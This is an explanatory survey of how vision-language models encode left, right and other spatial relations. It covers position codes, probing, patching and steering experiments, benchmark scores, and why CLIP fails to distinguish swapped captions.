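# How vision-language models represent spatial relations: probing and intervention

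## How vision-language models handle space, and how researchers look inside them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People often ask chat assistants built on VLMs about space, such as which shelf a box stands on, whether a van is behind a car, or whether the keys are in a drawer. Researchers have measured for several years how often VLMs answer such questions correctly. More recently, some have looked for the spatial relation in the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. If they find it, they still have to test whether the network uses it, because a network can hold a piece of information and still base its answer on something else.

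Take a photograph of a cup and a plate on a table, and the question "Is the cup left of the plate?"

### From pixels to an answer

The model starts by cutting the photograph into small square patches. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, ran the open model InternVL3-2B on pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, which gives a grid of 32 by 32 patches, each 14 pixels wide. ("Open" means that the developers publish the model's weights, so that anyone can run and inspect it; "2B" stands for about two billion weights.)

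A vision encoder then uses a stack of layers to turn each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In each layer, the patches exchange information through attention. The layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each patch, and a patch receives information mainly from patches whose keys match its query. By the last layer, the vector for a patch on the cup's rim can hold much more than the colour of its 14 by 14 pixels, including information from other patches.

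Next, a small connecting network projects these vectors to the size that the language model works with, and usually combines them into fewer vectors. InternVL3's 1,024 patches become 256 image tokens, so each token stands for a block of four patches. Qwen3-VL, an open model family used in many of the experiments, does the same with a two-layer network. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), features from three different depths of the vision encoder also go straight into the first three layers of the language model, where the model adds them to what is already there. Editing only the image tokens at the input of Qwen3-VL therefore leaves part of the visual signal unchanged.

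The language model receives one sequence, with the image tokens first and the words of the question after them. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the processing of the word "cup" can use the whole image, but the processing of the image tokens can't use the question. An activation is the vector that the network holds for one token at one layer, and nearly all the experiments read or edit activations. The final layer's activation at the last token of the prompt yields a score for every possible next word. If "yes" scores above "no", the answer is yes. Experimenters often compare just those two scores, without having the model generate a sentence.

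Contrastive models are an older family, of which CLIP is the best known. A contrastive model encodes an image and a caption separately and scores how well they match, but does not generate text. These models matter here partly because VLM builders reuse their vision encoders. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5, for example, as essentially a bridge from CLIP's encoder to a language model.

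### Where position enters

Attention alone does not encode how patches are arranged, so shuffling the patches of the photograph would leave each patch's vector unchanged. The network therefore needs a position code, and current encoders use two designs for it.

The simpler method is the learned absolute embedding. During training, the model learns one vector for each cell of the grid, and the encoder adds it to the patch's own vector before the first layer. For a patch showing part of a cup in row 20, column 5, the first layer receives the patch's content vector plus the vector for (20, 5). InternVL3 uses this method.

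Qwen2.5-VL uses a two-dimensional rotary code (2D-RoPE) instead. It adds nothing to the patch. In every layer it rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to the patch's row and column. For a single pair of coordinates that turns by an angle θ per column, the match between a query q in column w₁ and a key k in column w₂ is

(R(θw₁)q) · (R(θw₂)k) = q · R(θ(w₂ − w₁))k

where R(a) is a rotation by the angle a. Only the difference w₂ − w₁ survives on the right-hand side. The code thus supplies how far apart two patches are and in which direction, and leaves out the column number itself. A real encoder has many such pairs turning at different rates, some for rows and some for columns. Qwen3-VL has both designs at once, a rotary code and an absolute one that stretches to fit the size of the image.

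Position then enters a second time in the language model, which also gives every token a position id. InternVL3 numbers the tokens consecutively, row by row, so in a 16-by-16 grid of image tokens the neighbour directly below is 16 steps away. The Qwen models use a multimodal rotary code, M-RoPE, which gives each token three ids, for time, height and width. *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains that because a text token has no height or width, its three ids take the same value and the code reduces to ordinary one-dimensional rotary coding. Qwen2.5-VL gave each id its own block of rotation rates. Qwen3-VL interleaves the rates across the three ids so that each axis gets both fast and slow rotations, a change its developers made for long videos.

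The language model has other clues to position besides the ids. Because each token draws only on earlier tokens, the model could use the order of the sequence to determine that one image token comes before another, even if every id were wrong. The image content also provides clues, since a hand or a printed word looks different in a mirror, whatever position code its patches carry.

Flipping a photograph changes the content of the patches, the encoder's code for the cup, the ids and the order all at once. If the model's answer also changes, the model is sensitive to the layout, but this doesn't show which of these signals it relies on.

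### Kinds of spatial relation

"Left of" is a projective relation, which means it depends on an axis or a viewpoint. A cup that is left of a plate from one side of a table is right of it from the opposite side. "Above", "behind" and "in front of" are projective too. The viewpoint can be unclear, since "left of the chair" may mean the viewer's left or the chair's own left. VLMs tend to interpret such phrases from the camera's position.

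"Inside" and "touching" are topological relations, which depend on boundaries and contact. A spoon in a cup is still in the cup when seen from another side of the table or in a mirror. These relations are hard for a machine to judge from a photograph because the outlines of two objects can meet in the image even when one object is well behind the other. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes, counts two objects as touching when their surfaces are less than 0.02 units apart in the scene. It contrasts this with the cue a reader of the flat picture would use, which is whether the two outlines come within three pixels of each other.

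Motion and path relations, such as "towards", "into" and "across", describe change over time. A single frame of a hand near a cup could show the hand reaching for the cup or letting go of it. A VLM gets the missing information from a series of frames, which Qwen3-VL labels with text timestamps.

A single everyday preposition can combine several of these classes. A cup "on" a plate is above it, touches it and rests on it. Experiments can mix the classes too. Cui, Yang and colleagues point out that in one common photo set, the vertical questions ask about support ("on" or "under"), while the horizontal ones relate two separate objects, so a difference in results between the two kinds of question does not establish a difference between the axes. Cognitive linguists use another grouping, based on image schemas. These are recurring patterns of bodily experience, such as CONTAINMENT or PATH, which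 they argue structure concepts.

### Three tests

The activation of one token at one layer, written h, is a vector of perhaps a few thousand unlabeled numbers. Researchers have three main ways to find out what information h contains and what it does.

The linear probe is a small classifier. An experimenter runs the model on many photographs, stores h for the word "cup" each time, and notes whether the cup stood on the left or on the right. The probe is the formula

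y = Wh + b

with one row of weights in W for each class, an offset b, and the highest value in y as the verdict. Only W and b change during fitting; the VLM stays as it is. If the probe classifies new photographs well, then the information is present in h, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. That is worth knowing, because the next layer of the network also begins with weighted sums and could extract it in the same way. Whether it does so, the probe cannot show. A failed probe leaves a gap as well: the information may sit at another token, or in a form that no weighted sum recovers.

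Activation patching tests for effects. It needs two inputs, say the photograph x and its mirror image x′, with the same question. The experimenter runs the model on both, then runs it on x again and, at one chosen place, overwrites the activation:

replace h(x) by h(x′), then compute the remaining layers as usual.

If the answer moves from the one for x to the one for x′, that activation carries something on which the answer depends. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, score such experiments by the average probability of the word that the swap should produce. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, use a ratio:

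shift = (P(x) − P(patched)) / (P(x) − P(x′))

where P is the probability of the originally correct word. If "left" has probability 0.9 on the photograph, 0.1 on the mirror image and 0.5 after the patch, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. A ratio like this needs some care. When Kang and colleagues swapped activations between an image and a recoloured copy, as a control, the values swung between roughly −20 and 20. Recolouring hardly changes the answer to a left–right question, so the denominator presumably came close to zero.

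Patching replaces the whole activation vector, changing everything in it that differs between the two inputs, so it does not show what the activation represents. A null result does not prove that the activation is unused, because another part of the network may contain the same information.

Steering needs no second input. The experimenter adds a chosen vector v, scaled by a strength α, and lets the model carry on from

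h + αv.

If v stands for "further right", adding it to the activation should shift the model's answers towards "right", and subtracting it should shift them towards "left". Success shows that v can control the answer, but not that the model relies on v in ordinary use. A strong enough push can also produce activations that no photograph would, and the model's behaviour there is weak evidence of how it normally works.

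The tests can disagree, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the activation of "cup" has only two components, h = (h₁, h₂). The first is around +5 when the cup is on the left and around −5 when it is on the right, but it is noisy and has the wrong sign in 10 of 200 test photographs. The second is always exactly +0.1 for left and −0.1 for right. Fitting a probe normally includes a penalty on large weights, and the probe would need a very large weight to make any use of h₂. The fitted probe is therefore effectively y = h₁, with a positive value meaning "left". It is correct on 190 of the 200 photographs, or 95%.

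The later layers of this imaginary model, however, compute the lead of "yes" over "no" as 20 × h₂. One photograph gives h = (6, 0.1), so the lead is 2 and the model answers yes, the cup is left of the plate. The mirror image gives (−5, −0.1). Patching only the direction that the probe found turns h into (−5, 0.1). The probe's output flips to "right", but the lead is still 20 × 0.1 = 2 and the answer is still yes. The same happens with the other 199 photographs, so a probe with 95% accuracy has found a direction that changes no answers. Steering along that direction would also fail, at any strength. Patching the full vector changes the lead to −2 and the answer to no, which shows that the experimenter had chosen the right token but the wrong direction within it.

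### Necessity, sufficiency and controls

Interventions can test whether a signal is necessary or sufficient for an answer. To test necessity, researchers corrupt the signal in a run that otherwise works and see whether the answer becomes wrong. To test sufficiency, they insert the signal into a run that would otherwise give a different answer and see whether the matching answer appears. A signal can pass one test and fail the other. If a network stores the cup's position twice, deleting either copy may change nothing because the remaining copy is enough. A signal can also be necessary without being sufficient, just as a radio needs power to play a programme but the power cable doesn't carry the programme.

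Cui, Yang and colleagues treat sufficiency as a matter of degree. They edit one signal without changing any pixels, then measure the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer as it does when the image is actually flipped.

An internal representation can influence a model's answers even when the model performs nearly as well without it. In *S-Mind*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to write special tokens whose activations hold the layout of a scene, and to write new ones whenever the reasoning moves to a new viewpoint. They note, "Decodability, however, does not imply use", so they tested for use by replacing the activations of the latest tokens with those from before any change of viewpoint. This changed 9.05% of the answers on a test of spatial reasoning across several views, mostly from right to wrong. It changed 20.86% where the question placed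 the viewer at a spot that no photograph showed. Removing all the tokens, however, lowered average accuracy over four benchmarks by only 2.37 points, because the training had also changed the rest of the network.

None of these percentages means much without a control, and different tests call for different ones.

The usual control for a probe is to shuffle the labels, assigning "left" and "right" to the training examples at random, and fit it again. If the probe still scores well, it has enough freedom to memorise, and its accuracy on the true labels is weaker evidence of what the network represents. Dan adds a comparison with a predictor that gets only measurements of the picture, such as the outlines of the objects. A probe that does no better than this predictor has found nothing the network computed beyond what was already in the picture.

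For steering, and for many patches, the control is a random vector of the same norm (length), because any large enough perturbation can change an answer, especially when there are only two to choose from. Kang and colleagues built vectors for locations in the image, which they call spatial IDs, and added them to the words for the objects to reverse the answer. In 11 VLMs, this reversed the preference between the correct word and its opposite on a median of 64.6% of the examples, while random vectors of the same norm did so on 29.5%. The spatial IDs therefore have a real effect, but a large part of the 64.6% has nothing to do with location. Fu and colleagues ran the same check, and their random perturbation changed 1.62% of the answers, compared with the 9.05% above.

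Off-axis questions also check whether an edit changes more than the relation it targets. An edit meant to swap left and right should not change the answer to "Is the cup above the plate?" If that answer changes along with the left-right answer, the edit has probably garbled the image. Offering four options instead of two helps for a similar reason. A change from "left" to "right" is the intended effect, while a change from "left" to "on" means the edit merely disrupted the model. With only two options, researchers can't distinguish these cases.

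Researchers also replace the photograph with a plain grey or black image and count how many answers stay correct, since those did not need the picture. The share can be large. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) collected pairs of yes/no questions that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B had got wrong, and trained classifiers on the wording alone. The classifiers answered both questions correctly in 73.2% of the pairs held back for testing. Qi and Wang also used black images, but warned that a black image is an odd input, so a model's behaviour on it is an imperfect guide to how far it relies on real images.

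### Benchmarks and current scores

Three sets of test questions recur throughout this research:

- What'sUp, which Kamath and colleagues published in 2023, consists of staged photographs of two objects in four arrangements: left, right, on and under in one part, and left, right, in front and behind in the other.
- COCO-spatial, from the same group, takes everyday scenes from the COCO photo collection and asks about the relations in them; Cui, Prakash and colleagues count 2,687 images.
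- CV-Bench has four tasks, which *MoLE* (2026) lists as spatial relationship and counting in its 2D half, and depth order and relative distance in its 3D half. The overall score is the mean of the two halves.

VLMs did badly on spatial questions when the tests were new, and papers still cite those failures, but scores have changed a good deal since. *Anvil* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compiles CV-Bench results for older and newer models. Fu and colleagues tested two of the strongest systems of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on harder questions from BLINK and ViewSpatial. Some of BLINK's spatial questions span several views, and ViewSpatial asks how a scene is laid out from a given viewpoint, sometimes that of a person in the picture.

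| Test | Model | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, choice of caption | Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.6% | Qi and Wang |
| CV-Bench, left or right only | InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | Cui, Yang and colleagues |
| CV-Bench, left or right only | Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | Cui, Yang and colleagues |
| CV-Bench, overall | GPT-4o | 78.6% | Ruan and colleagues |
| CV-Bench, overall | Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.7% | Ruan and colleagues |
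| CV-Bench, overall | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.0% | Ruan and colleagues |
| BLINK, spatial questions | GPT-6 Astra | 83.0% | Fu and colleagues |
| BLINK, spatial questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.8% | Fu and colleagues |
| ViewSpatial | GPT-6 Astra | 57.0% | Fu and colleagues |
| ViewSpatial | Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.0% | Fu and colleagues |

Good vision-language models, including some small ones, can nearly always tell which side an object is on in a clear photograph, from the camera's viewpoint. They have more difficulty with questions that require measurement or a change of viewpoint. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8% on relative position and 91.6% on depth, but 50.0% on translation and 27.4% on distance.

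A model can also score well by relying on cues that are usually right. For example, more distant objects usually appear higher in a photograph. Dan selected the CV-Bench photographs in which the lower object is farther away. On these, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, scored 10 to 22 points lower. More reasoning may recover much of such a loss. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode raised its score from 61.3% to 95.3% on SpatialTunnel, a test built around the same cue.

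The form of the question also matters. Qwen3-VL-8B was nearly perfect at choosing What'sUp captions, but it did much worse when Qi and Wang gave it pairs of opposite yes/no questions about other photographs and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. It got 91.8% of the left–right pairs right but only 42.9% of the above–below pairs. Some of the recorded failures were not model errors. One of the two researchers checked 100 failures by hand and found that 37 came from a wrong label in the data and another 18 were ambiguous.

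Nobody outside the companies that made them can probe or patch GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because their weights are not public. The experiments on mechanisms therefore use open models, most of them small. Cui, Prakash and colleagues, for instance, studied five models with 2 to 12 billion weights, and used only examples that the model answered correctly in their patching experiments.

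## The position code of the vision encoder as the source of left and right

When a VLM answers that the cup is left of the plate, the direction could have come from the content of the patches (such as which way the cup's handle points), the vision encoder's position code, or the ids or order of the image tokens in the language model.

Because flipping the photograph changes all three at once, researchers have left the pixels alone and edited the position signals inside the network.

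### Removing the position codes

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, removed or scrambled position codes and measured the effect on accuracy. In one test they gave every patch in the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same column number, so the rotary code no longer distinguished left from right. In another they gave every patch the same row number. The table shows accuracy on the What'sUp photographs, split by the correct answer, when the model chose among "left", "right", "on" and "under".

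| Edit to the encoder | Left | Right | On | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 91.3% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Same column number for all patches | 1.0% | 1.0% | 35.9% | 54.4% |
| Same row number for all patches | 46.6% | 78.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |

Without column numbers, the model answers almost no left–right questions correctly. The two axes don't separate perfectly, because either edit lowers accuracy for "on". They separate better in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose encoder uses learned absolute embeddings. Shuffling the columns there reduced accuracy for "left" and "right" to just under 50%, while accuracy for "on" and "under" stayed at 92.2% and 84.5%.

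After the edits, the model could still answer most questions about the attributes of objects. When Zhang and colleagues removed both row and column numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on those questions fell only from 90.8% to 85.9%, while accuracy on these photographs fell from 79.4% to 11.4%.

The same kind of edit did much less in the language model. Setting the height and width ids of all tokens to zero raised accuracy on the same photographs slightly, to 82.1%, and lowered it on the other What'sUp set from 93.9% to 87.8%. Setting the time ids to zero as well brought every score to about zero, including the one for attributes. That edit stopped the model from answering questions of any kind, so the result doesn't show where left and right come from.

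Mono-InternVL-2B was an exception among the three models tested. It builds vision into the language model instead of attaching a separately trained encoder. Shuffling position ids in its language model lowered its accuracy on What'sUp by 27.9 points, compared with 15.0 points for shuffling the encoder's. This isn't strong evidence, because its accuracy was only 37.5% before shuffling, but the encoder's dominance may depend on how a model is built.

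These experiments show that Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs the encoder's column code, but not that the code determines the direction of the answer. Guessing among four options would give about 25% accuracy, so a model that scores 1% must be choosing wrong options systematically, and accuracy alone doesn't reveal which ones.

### How a rotary code makes left and right opposites

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, worked out what a two-dimensional rotary code should do to the two directions. They reduced the cup and the plate to one patch each. Half of each query and key vector rotates with the column, and the other half with the row. Write (q₀, q₁) for the column half of the cup's query, (k₀, k₁) for the column half of the plate's key, and d for the cup's column minus the plate's. The column half then adds

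(q₀k₀ + q₁k₁) cos(dθ) + (q₀k₁ − q₁k₀) sin(dθ)

to the match between the two patches. If the cup is m columns to the left, d = −m, and if it is m columns to the right, d = +m. The cosine is the same in both cases, but the sine changes sign. "Left" and "right" therefore differ by a term that is equal in size and opposite in sign. "In front of" and "behind" change the row half, which uses different components of the vectors. The derivation leaves out other patches and the normalisation of attention, so it is a prediction about a trained encoder and needed a test.

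For that test, Li and colleagues took image tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and subtracted the average vector of the reference object from that of the object being located. They did this 100 times for each of the four relations and plotted the results in two dimensions. The differences for "left" and "right" pointed in opposite directions, roughly at right angles to those for "in front of" and "behind", and the pattern broke down when they removed the rotary code. Blending vectors from "right" photographs into the objects of "left" photographs lowered the model's performance, but blending in vectors from "behind" photographs did not.

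The sine term can be small compared with the rest of the match. In Qwen2-VL-2B, on left–right questions, the row half contributed about 1.5 times as much attention from the located object to the reference object as the column half, although only the column half distinguishes left from right. Li and colleagues then sped up the encoder's slower rotations, without training, and accuracy on one What'sUp set rose from 53.2% to 58.3%. The larger Qwen2-VL-7B improved only from 87.8% to 89.0%.

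### Mirroring the code and keeping the pixels

Cui, Yang and colleagues replaced the column code with a specific wrong one and predicted the answer that should follow. The procedure for a left–right question has four steps:

1. Ask the question about the photograph and record the option whose letter gets the highest score.
2. Flip the photograph horizontally, ask again and record the new answer.
3. Go back to the original photograph. Inside the encoder, give each patch in column w the position code of column W − 1 − w, where W is the number of columns. Leave every pixel as it was.
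4. Compare the answer from step 3 with the answer from step 2.

On a grid with four columns (W = 4), columns 0, 1, 2 and 3 get the codes of columns 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the cup is in column 0 and the plate is in column 2, they get the codes of columns 3 and 1. These are the same codes they have in the flipped photograph, but nothing else matches that photograph.

| | Cup's handle | Column code of cup and plate | Arrives first in the language model |
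|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | points left | 0 and 2 | cup |
| Flipped photograph | points right | 3 and 1 | plate |
| Photograph with mirrored code | points left | 3 and 1 | cup |

Mirroring changes d from −2 to +2 in the formula above, which reverses the sign of the sine term and leaves the cosine term unchanged. For the learned embeddings of InternVL3, the edit uses the vector of the mirrored cell instead. In Qwen3-VL, the experimenters mirrored the rotary and absolute codes together.

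If the model gives the flipped photograph's answer, mirroring the code is enough to change the answer, at least on that question. Cui, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this outcome follows partly from the architecture. Apart from the position code, an encoder processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies, so mirroring the code is almost the same as moving every patch to the opposite column without mirroring its contents. Some answers were therefore bound to change, but the experiment measures how many did and how little the remaining differences from a flipped photograph matter.

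The main results come from CV-Bench. The first two columns of numbers cover all 383 left–right questions. The last two cover only questions that the model answered correctly both on the photograph and on its flipped version, which excludes answers that didn't depend on the layout to begin with.

| Model | Same answer on photograph and flip | Same answer with mirrored code and on flip | Left–right answers changed by mirrored code | Up–down answers changed by mirrored code |
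|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 95.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 93.9% | 3.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.0% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

In the first three models, 84.3 to 93.2% of the answers match those for a real flip, and very few up–down answers change. Both designs of position code give this result. The 3B model provides weaker evidence because it tends to answer "left". It did so on 71.0% of the questions, although "left" was correct on only 47.8%. Mirroring the code changed all of its correct "right" answers but only 62.2% of its correct "left" answers, so some of the changes to "left" probably reflect this bias. In the 7B model, the two rates were 97.7% and 92.8%.

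In the reverse test, the experimenters flipped the pixels and then flipped the column codes back, which mirrored the contents of the patches but not their coded positions. The answer moved away from the flipped photograph's answer on 84.1% of the questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91.4% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 76.0% in InternVL3-2B. Mirrored content therefore has little influence on left and right in these models when it disagrees with the position code.

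### How much of the effect is disruption

These CV-Bench questions offer only two options, so an edit that merely disrupted the encoder could look like successful mirroring. Cui, Yang and colleagues ran two controls to check for this, and the results make the edit's effect much harder to interpret.

The half-grid shift moves every column code by half the width of the image and wraps round at the edge, so columns 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the four-column grid become 2, 3, 0 and 1. Although this is not a mirror, it changed 77.6 to 84.0% of the left–right answers on CV-Bench. Some of these changes may have the same cause as those under the mirror, because the shift also makes the cup in column 0 and the plate in column 2 swap sides. But two objects in the same half of the image keep their order. In the three Qwen models, the shift changed more answers when it reversed the order of the objects than when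 it kept it. In InternVL3-2B, it changed 82.6% of the answers when it reversed the order and 96.8% when it kept it, the opposite of what a model that follows the order should do.

The other control shuffles the columns at random. One shuffle might give columns 0, 1, 2 and 3 the codes 2, 0, 3 and 1. The cup's code is then 2 and the plate's is 3, so the cup is still to the left, but columns that were neighbours now have codes two or three apart. Shuffles like this separate the effect of reversing two objects from the effect of a damaged code. For 57 to 63% of the questions in the last columns of the table, the experimenters could locate both objects from the annotations of the source photographs and sort the shuffles by whether each one reversed the objects.

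Shuffles that kept the objects' order in the position code still changed 16.6% of the answers in Qwen3-VL-4B, 31.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and over 40% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B. Since the order was the same, these changes show that the shuffling itself disrupted the models. Shuffles that reversed the order changed more answers, by 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points depending on the model, so the answers also tend to follow the objects' order in the code.

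Even this has another possible explanation. Reversing the cup and the plate often moves the cup into the other half of the image, so a model whose answer depended only on which half the cup was in would produce much the same result. The experimenters devised the comparison after seeing their main results, and it can't show which explanation is right.

What'sUp is a stricter test because it has four options, so a changed answer chosen at random from the other three would be the opposite side one time in three. Mirroring the column code changed at least 99% of the left–right answers that the models had got right on both versions of the photograph. Most switched to the opposite side: 72.1% of all these answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 82.3% in the 3B model, 90.6% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 94.9% in InternVL3-2B. The remaining 27.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched to "on" or "under", which suggests that the edit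 also disrupts the model's processing in addition to reversing left and right.

In the Qwen models, random shuffles sent only 3 to 39% of the answers they changed to the opposite side, and in most cases less than a third. The half-grid shift sent 67 to 97% of its changed answers there. A switch to the opposite side therefore seems to require a rearrangement that keeps most neighbouring columns together, and the mirror is not the only one that works. In InternVL3-2B, random shuffles sent 40 to 84% of the changed answers to the opposite side, so for that model the four answer options are less useful for telling a reversed direction from general damage.

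Some evidence comes from a task without answer options. The experimenters asked the Qwen2.5-VL models to draw a box around an object described with the word "left" or "right", in photographs with another object of the same kind on the other side. With the mirrored code, about 57% of the boxes matched the box the model drew on the flipped photograph. Without the edit, 3.8% did in the 7B model and 5.7% in the 3B model. If the edit had merely disrupted the models, their boxes would be unlikely to match so often.

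Mirroring the position code damages other abilities. Accuracy at reading single printed words dropped to zero, although about a third of the readings began with the word's last letters in reverse order. Counting accuracy fell by 15.6 points in the 3B model and 18.3 in the 7B model. Flipping the photograph itself left counting accuracy unchanged, so mirroring the code does not have the same effect on the network as mirroring the photograph.

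### The language model's ids and token order

Cui, Yang and colleagues applied the same method to the language model. They left the encoder intact and mirrored the width ids that the language model gives to the image tokens. In every model they tested, this changed at most 2.8% of the answers to left–right questions that the model had answered correctly on both versions of the photograph.

Mirroring the width ids is a weak test in Qwen2.5-VL because the model's multimodal rotary code assigns them to the slowest rotations, which turn by at most 0.000178 radians per position. For an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring moves an id by up to 35 positions, which changes an angle by at most about 0.006 radians. An edit that small would have little effect even if the language model relied on the ids. The test is more informative in InternVL3-2B, whose language model uses all its rotation rates for the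 ids of the image tokens. Mirroring the ids there changed the angles by 0.32 radians on average, but only 2.5% of the answers changed. In Qwen3-VL-4B, where the width ids get both fast and slow rotations, 2.0% of the answers changed.

To test token order separately, the experimenters moved the image tokens to mirrored places in the sequence but kept each token's id. This changed 2.3% of all left–right answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.9% in the 7B model. Reversing the order of the rows, which shouldn't matter for left and right, changed slightly more. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the mirrored order changed 0.3% of the answers that had been correct on both versions.

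These results don't rule out that the language model can use its own position information. Removing the encoder's column code altogether lowered left–right accuracy to between 48.0 and 50.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, which is about chance, and changed up–down accuracy by at most 5.6 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 47 questions correctly on both the photograph and its flip, and InternVL3-2B answered 44. On these questions, mirroring the ids and the token order together changed nearly 30% of the answers. That could be a faint backup signal in the language model, although the number of questions is small.

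A clearer sign came from splitting photographs into two halves and having InternVL3-2B encode them separately, so that the encoder had no code for which half was which. Left–right accuracy fell from 73.1% with the whole image to 66.7% with the halves in their original order and 63.0% with them swapped. So the language model uses the order of the halves to some extent when the encoder can't supply it.

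### Where in the encoder the code matters

The encoder of Qwen2.5-VL has 32 layers. In 28 of them, a patch exchanges information only with patches in the same small window. The other four, which are evenly spaced and include the last layer, use global attention across the whole image. A rotary code acts in every layer, so Cui, Yang and colleagues could mirror it in some layers and not others. The figures are for the 7B model, again on questions it had answered correctly on both versions.

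| Layers with a mirrored column code | Left–right answers changed |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 95.4% |
| The four global layers | 95.4% |
| The last layer only | 72.5% |
| The first three global layers | 18.7% |
| The 28 windowed layers | 6.7% |

The windowed layers have little effect, as one would expect given that the cup and the plate usually lie in different windows. The last layer's dominance is harder to predict from the design. It is even stronger in the 3B model, where mirroring the last layer alone has the full effect.

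*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why a late layer can matter so much. It compares image classifiers whose encoders use absolute or rotary position codes, all trained without a language model. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In one encoder with an absolute code, 20 of 3,840 features tracked position, most of them responding to a band of one or two rows or columns. Erasing these features near the input reduced the accuracy of a linear probe for a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, and the later layers did not restore it. Adding back what the autoencoder had failed to capture restored part of the accuracy, so some position information lies outside these features.

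Encoders with a rotary code had no comparable features. Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the first six of the 12 layers, and by the last layer the network had rebuilt 50 to 71% of its spatial structure. They measured this structure by how closely the similarity of two patches follows their distance on the grid. A rotary code supplies position again in every layer, whereas an absolute code enters once and is carried forward. In Qwen2.5-VL, the last layer could therefore impose a mirrored layout on patches that the earlier layers had processed normally. The experiments show which rotations affect the answer, but not where in the encoder the direction first appears.

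Networks vary in how much they depend on their late rotations. One of the four rotary encoders, DINOv3, built most of its spatial structure early and kept it. Mannes and colleagues also tested an encoder with both kinds of position code, the combination that Qwen3-VL uses. When they removed its rotations, a probe could still read a patch's position with 88.6% accuracy, slightly better than before, but the encoder's accuracy at naming the object in the picture fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. The classifier could not properly use the position information that remained in the activations.

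### What spatial fine-tuning changes

If the encoder's position code supplies left and right, training on spatial questions might improve the encoder. To test this, Cui, Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B with SpatialLadder, a public version whose developers had trained it further for spatial reasoning. SpatialLadder scored 84.1% on the left–right and up–down questions of CV-Bench, while the original scored 76.1%. The team then built two hybrids from parts of the two models.

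| Vision encoder | Language model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.1% |
| SpatialLadder | SpatialLadder | 84.1% |
| Original | SpatialLadder | 85.3% |
| SpatialLadder | Original | 72.0% |

Combining the original encoder with the retrained language model keeps the whole gain. Combining the retrained encoder with the original language model does worse than the model SpatialLadder started from, perhaps because each part had adapted to a different version of the other. SpatialLadder still follows the encoder's position code. On questions where flipping the image changed its answer, mirroring the code gave the same new answer 87.5% of the time. The training therefore seems to have taught the language model to better use directions the encoder already provided. This evidence comes from a single model, and three other fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained much less or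 lost accuracy, so nobody knows yet whether spatial training usually works this way.

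## Why contrastive models lose direction when they match images to captions

A contrastive model such as CLIP also has a vision encoder with a position code, but its only output is a score for each caption. When two captions differ only in which object is on the left, CLIP gives the correct one the higher score about half the time, no better than guessing.

### One vector for the image and one for the caption

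The vision encoder condenses the whole photograph into a single vector x(I), and the text encoder condenses the caption into a single vector t(C). Both have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and that is the score:

score(I, C) = x(I) · t(C)

To choose between "cup left of plate" (C₁) and "plate left of cup" (C₂), the model needs the difference between two scores:

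x(I) · [t(C₁) − t(C₂)]

The two captions contain the same words, and their vectors lie close together. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance for 3,918 such pairs from VG-Relation, a test built from photographs with annotated relations. In CLIP the median distance was 0.225, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.97. For a pair at that distance, the image's scores with the two captions can differ by at most 0.225, and they differ by that much only if the image vector points exactly along the difference between the caption vectors.

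CLIP chose the correct caption for 49.6% of these pairs. No pair had identical caption vectors or tied scores, so the text encoder does distinguish the swapped captions. The caption vectors were about as far apart on pairs that CLIP got wrong as on pairs it got right. CLIP fails because the image vector does not consistently align with the difference between the caption vectors in a way that favours the correct caption. These measurements don't show whether the image vector lacks information about spatial direction or encodes it in a form that the caption difference misses.

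CLIP's training does little to teach it direction. It learns to pick out each image's own caption from among the captions of other images, and those captions usually name other objects. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who published VG-Relation in 2023, attributed the failure to the training task, because a model can succeed at it without learning how the objects are related.

### Small models that do learn left and right

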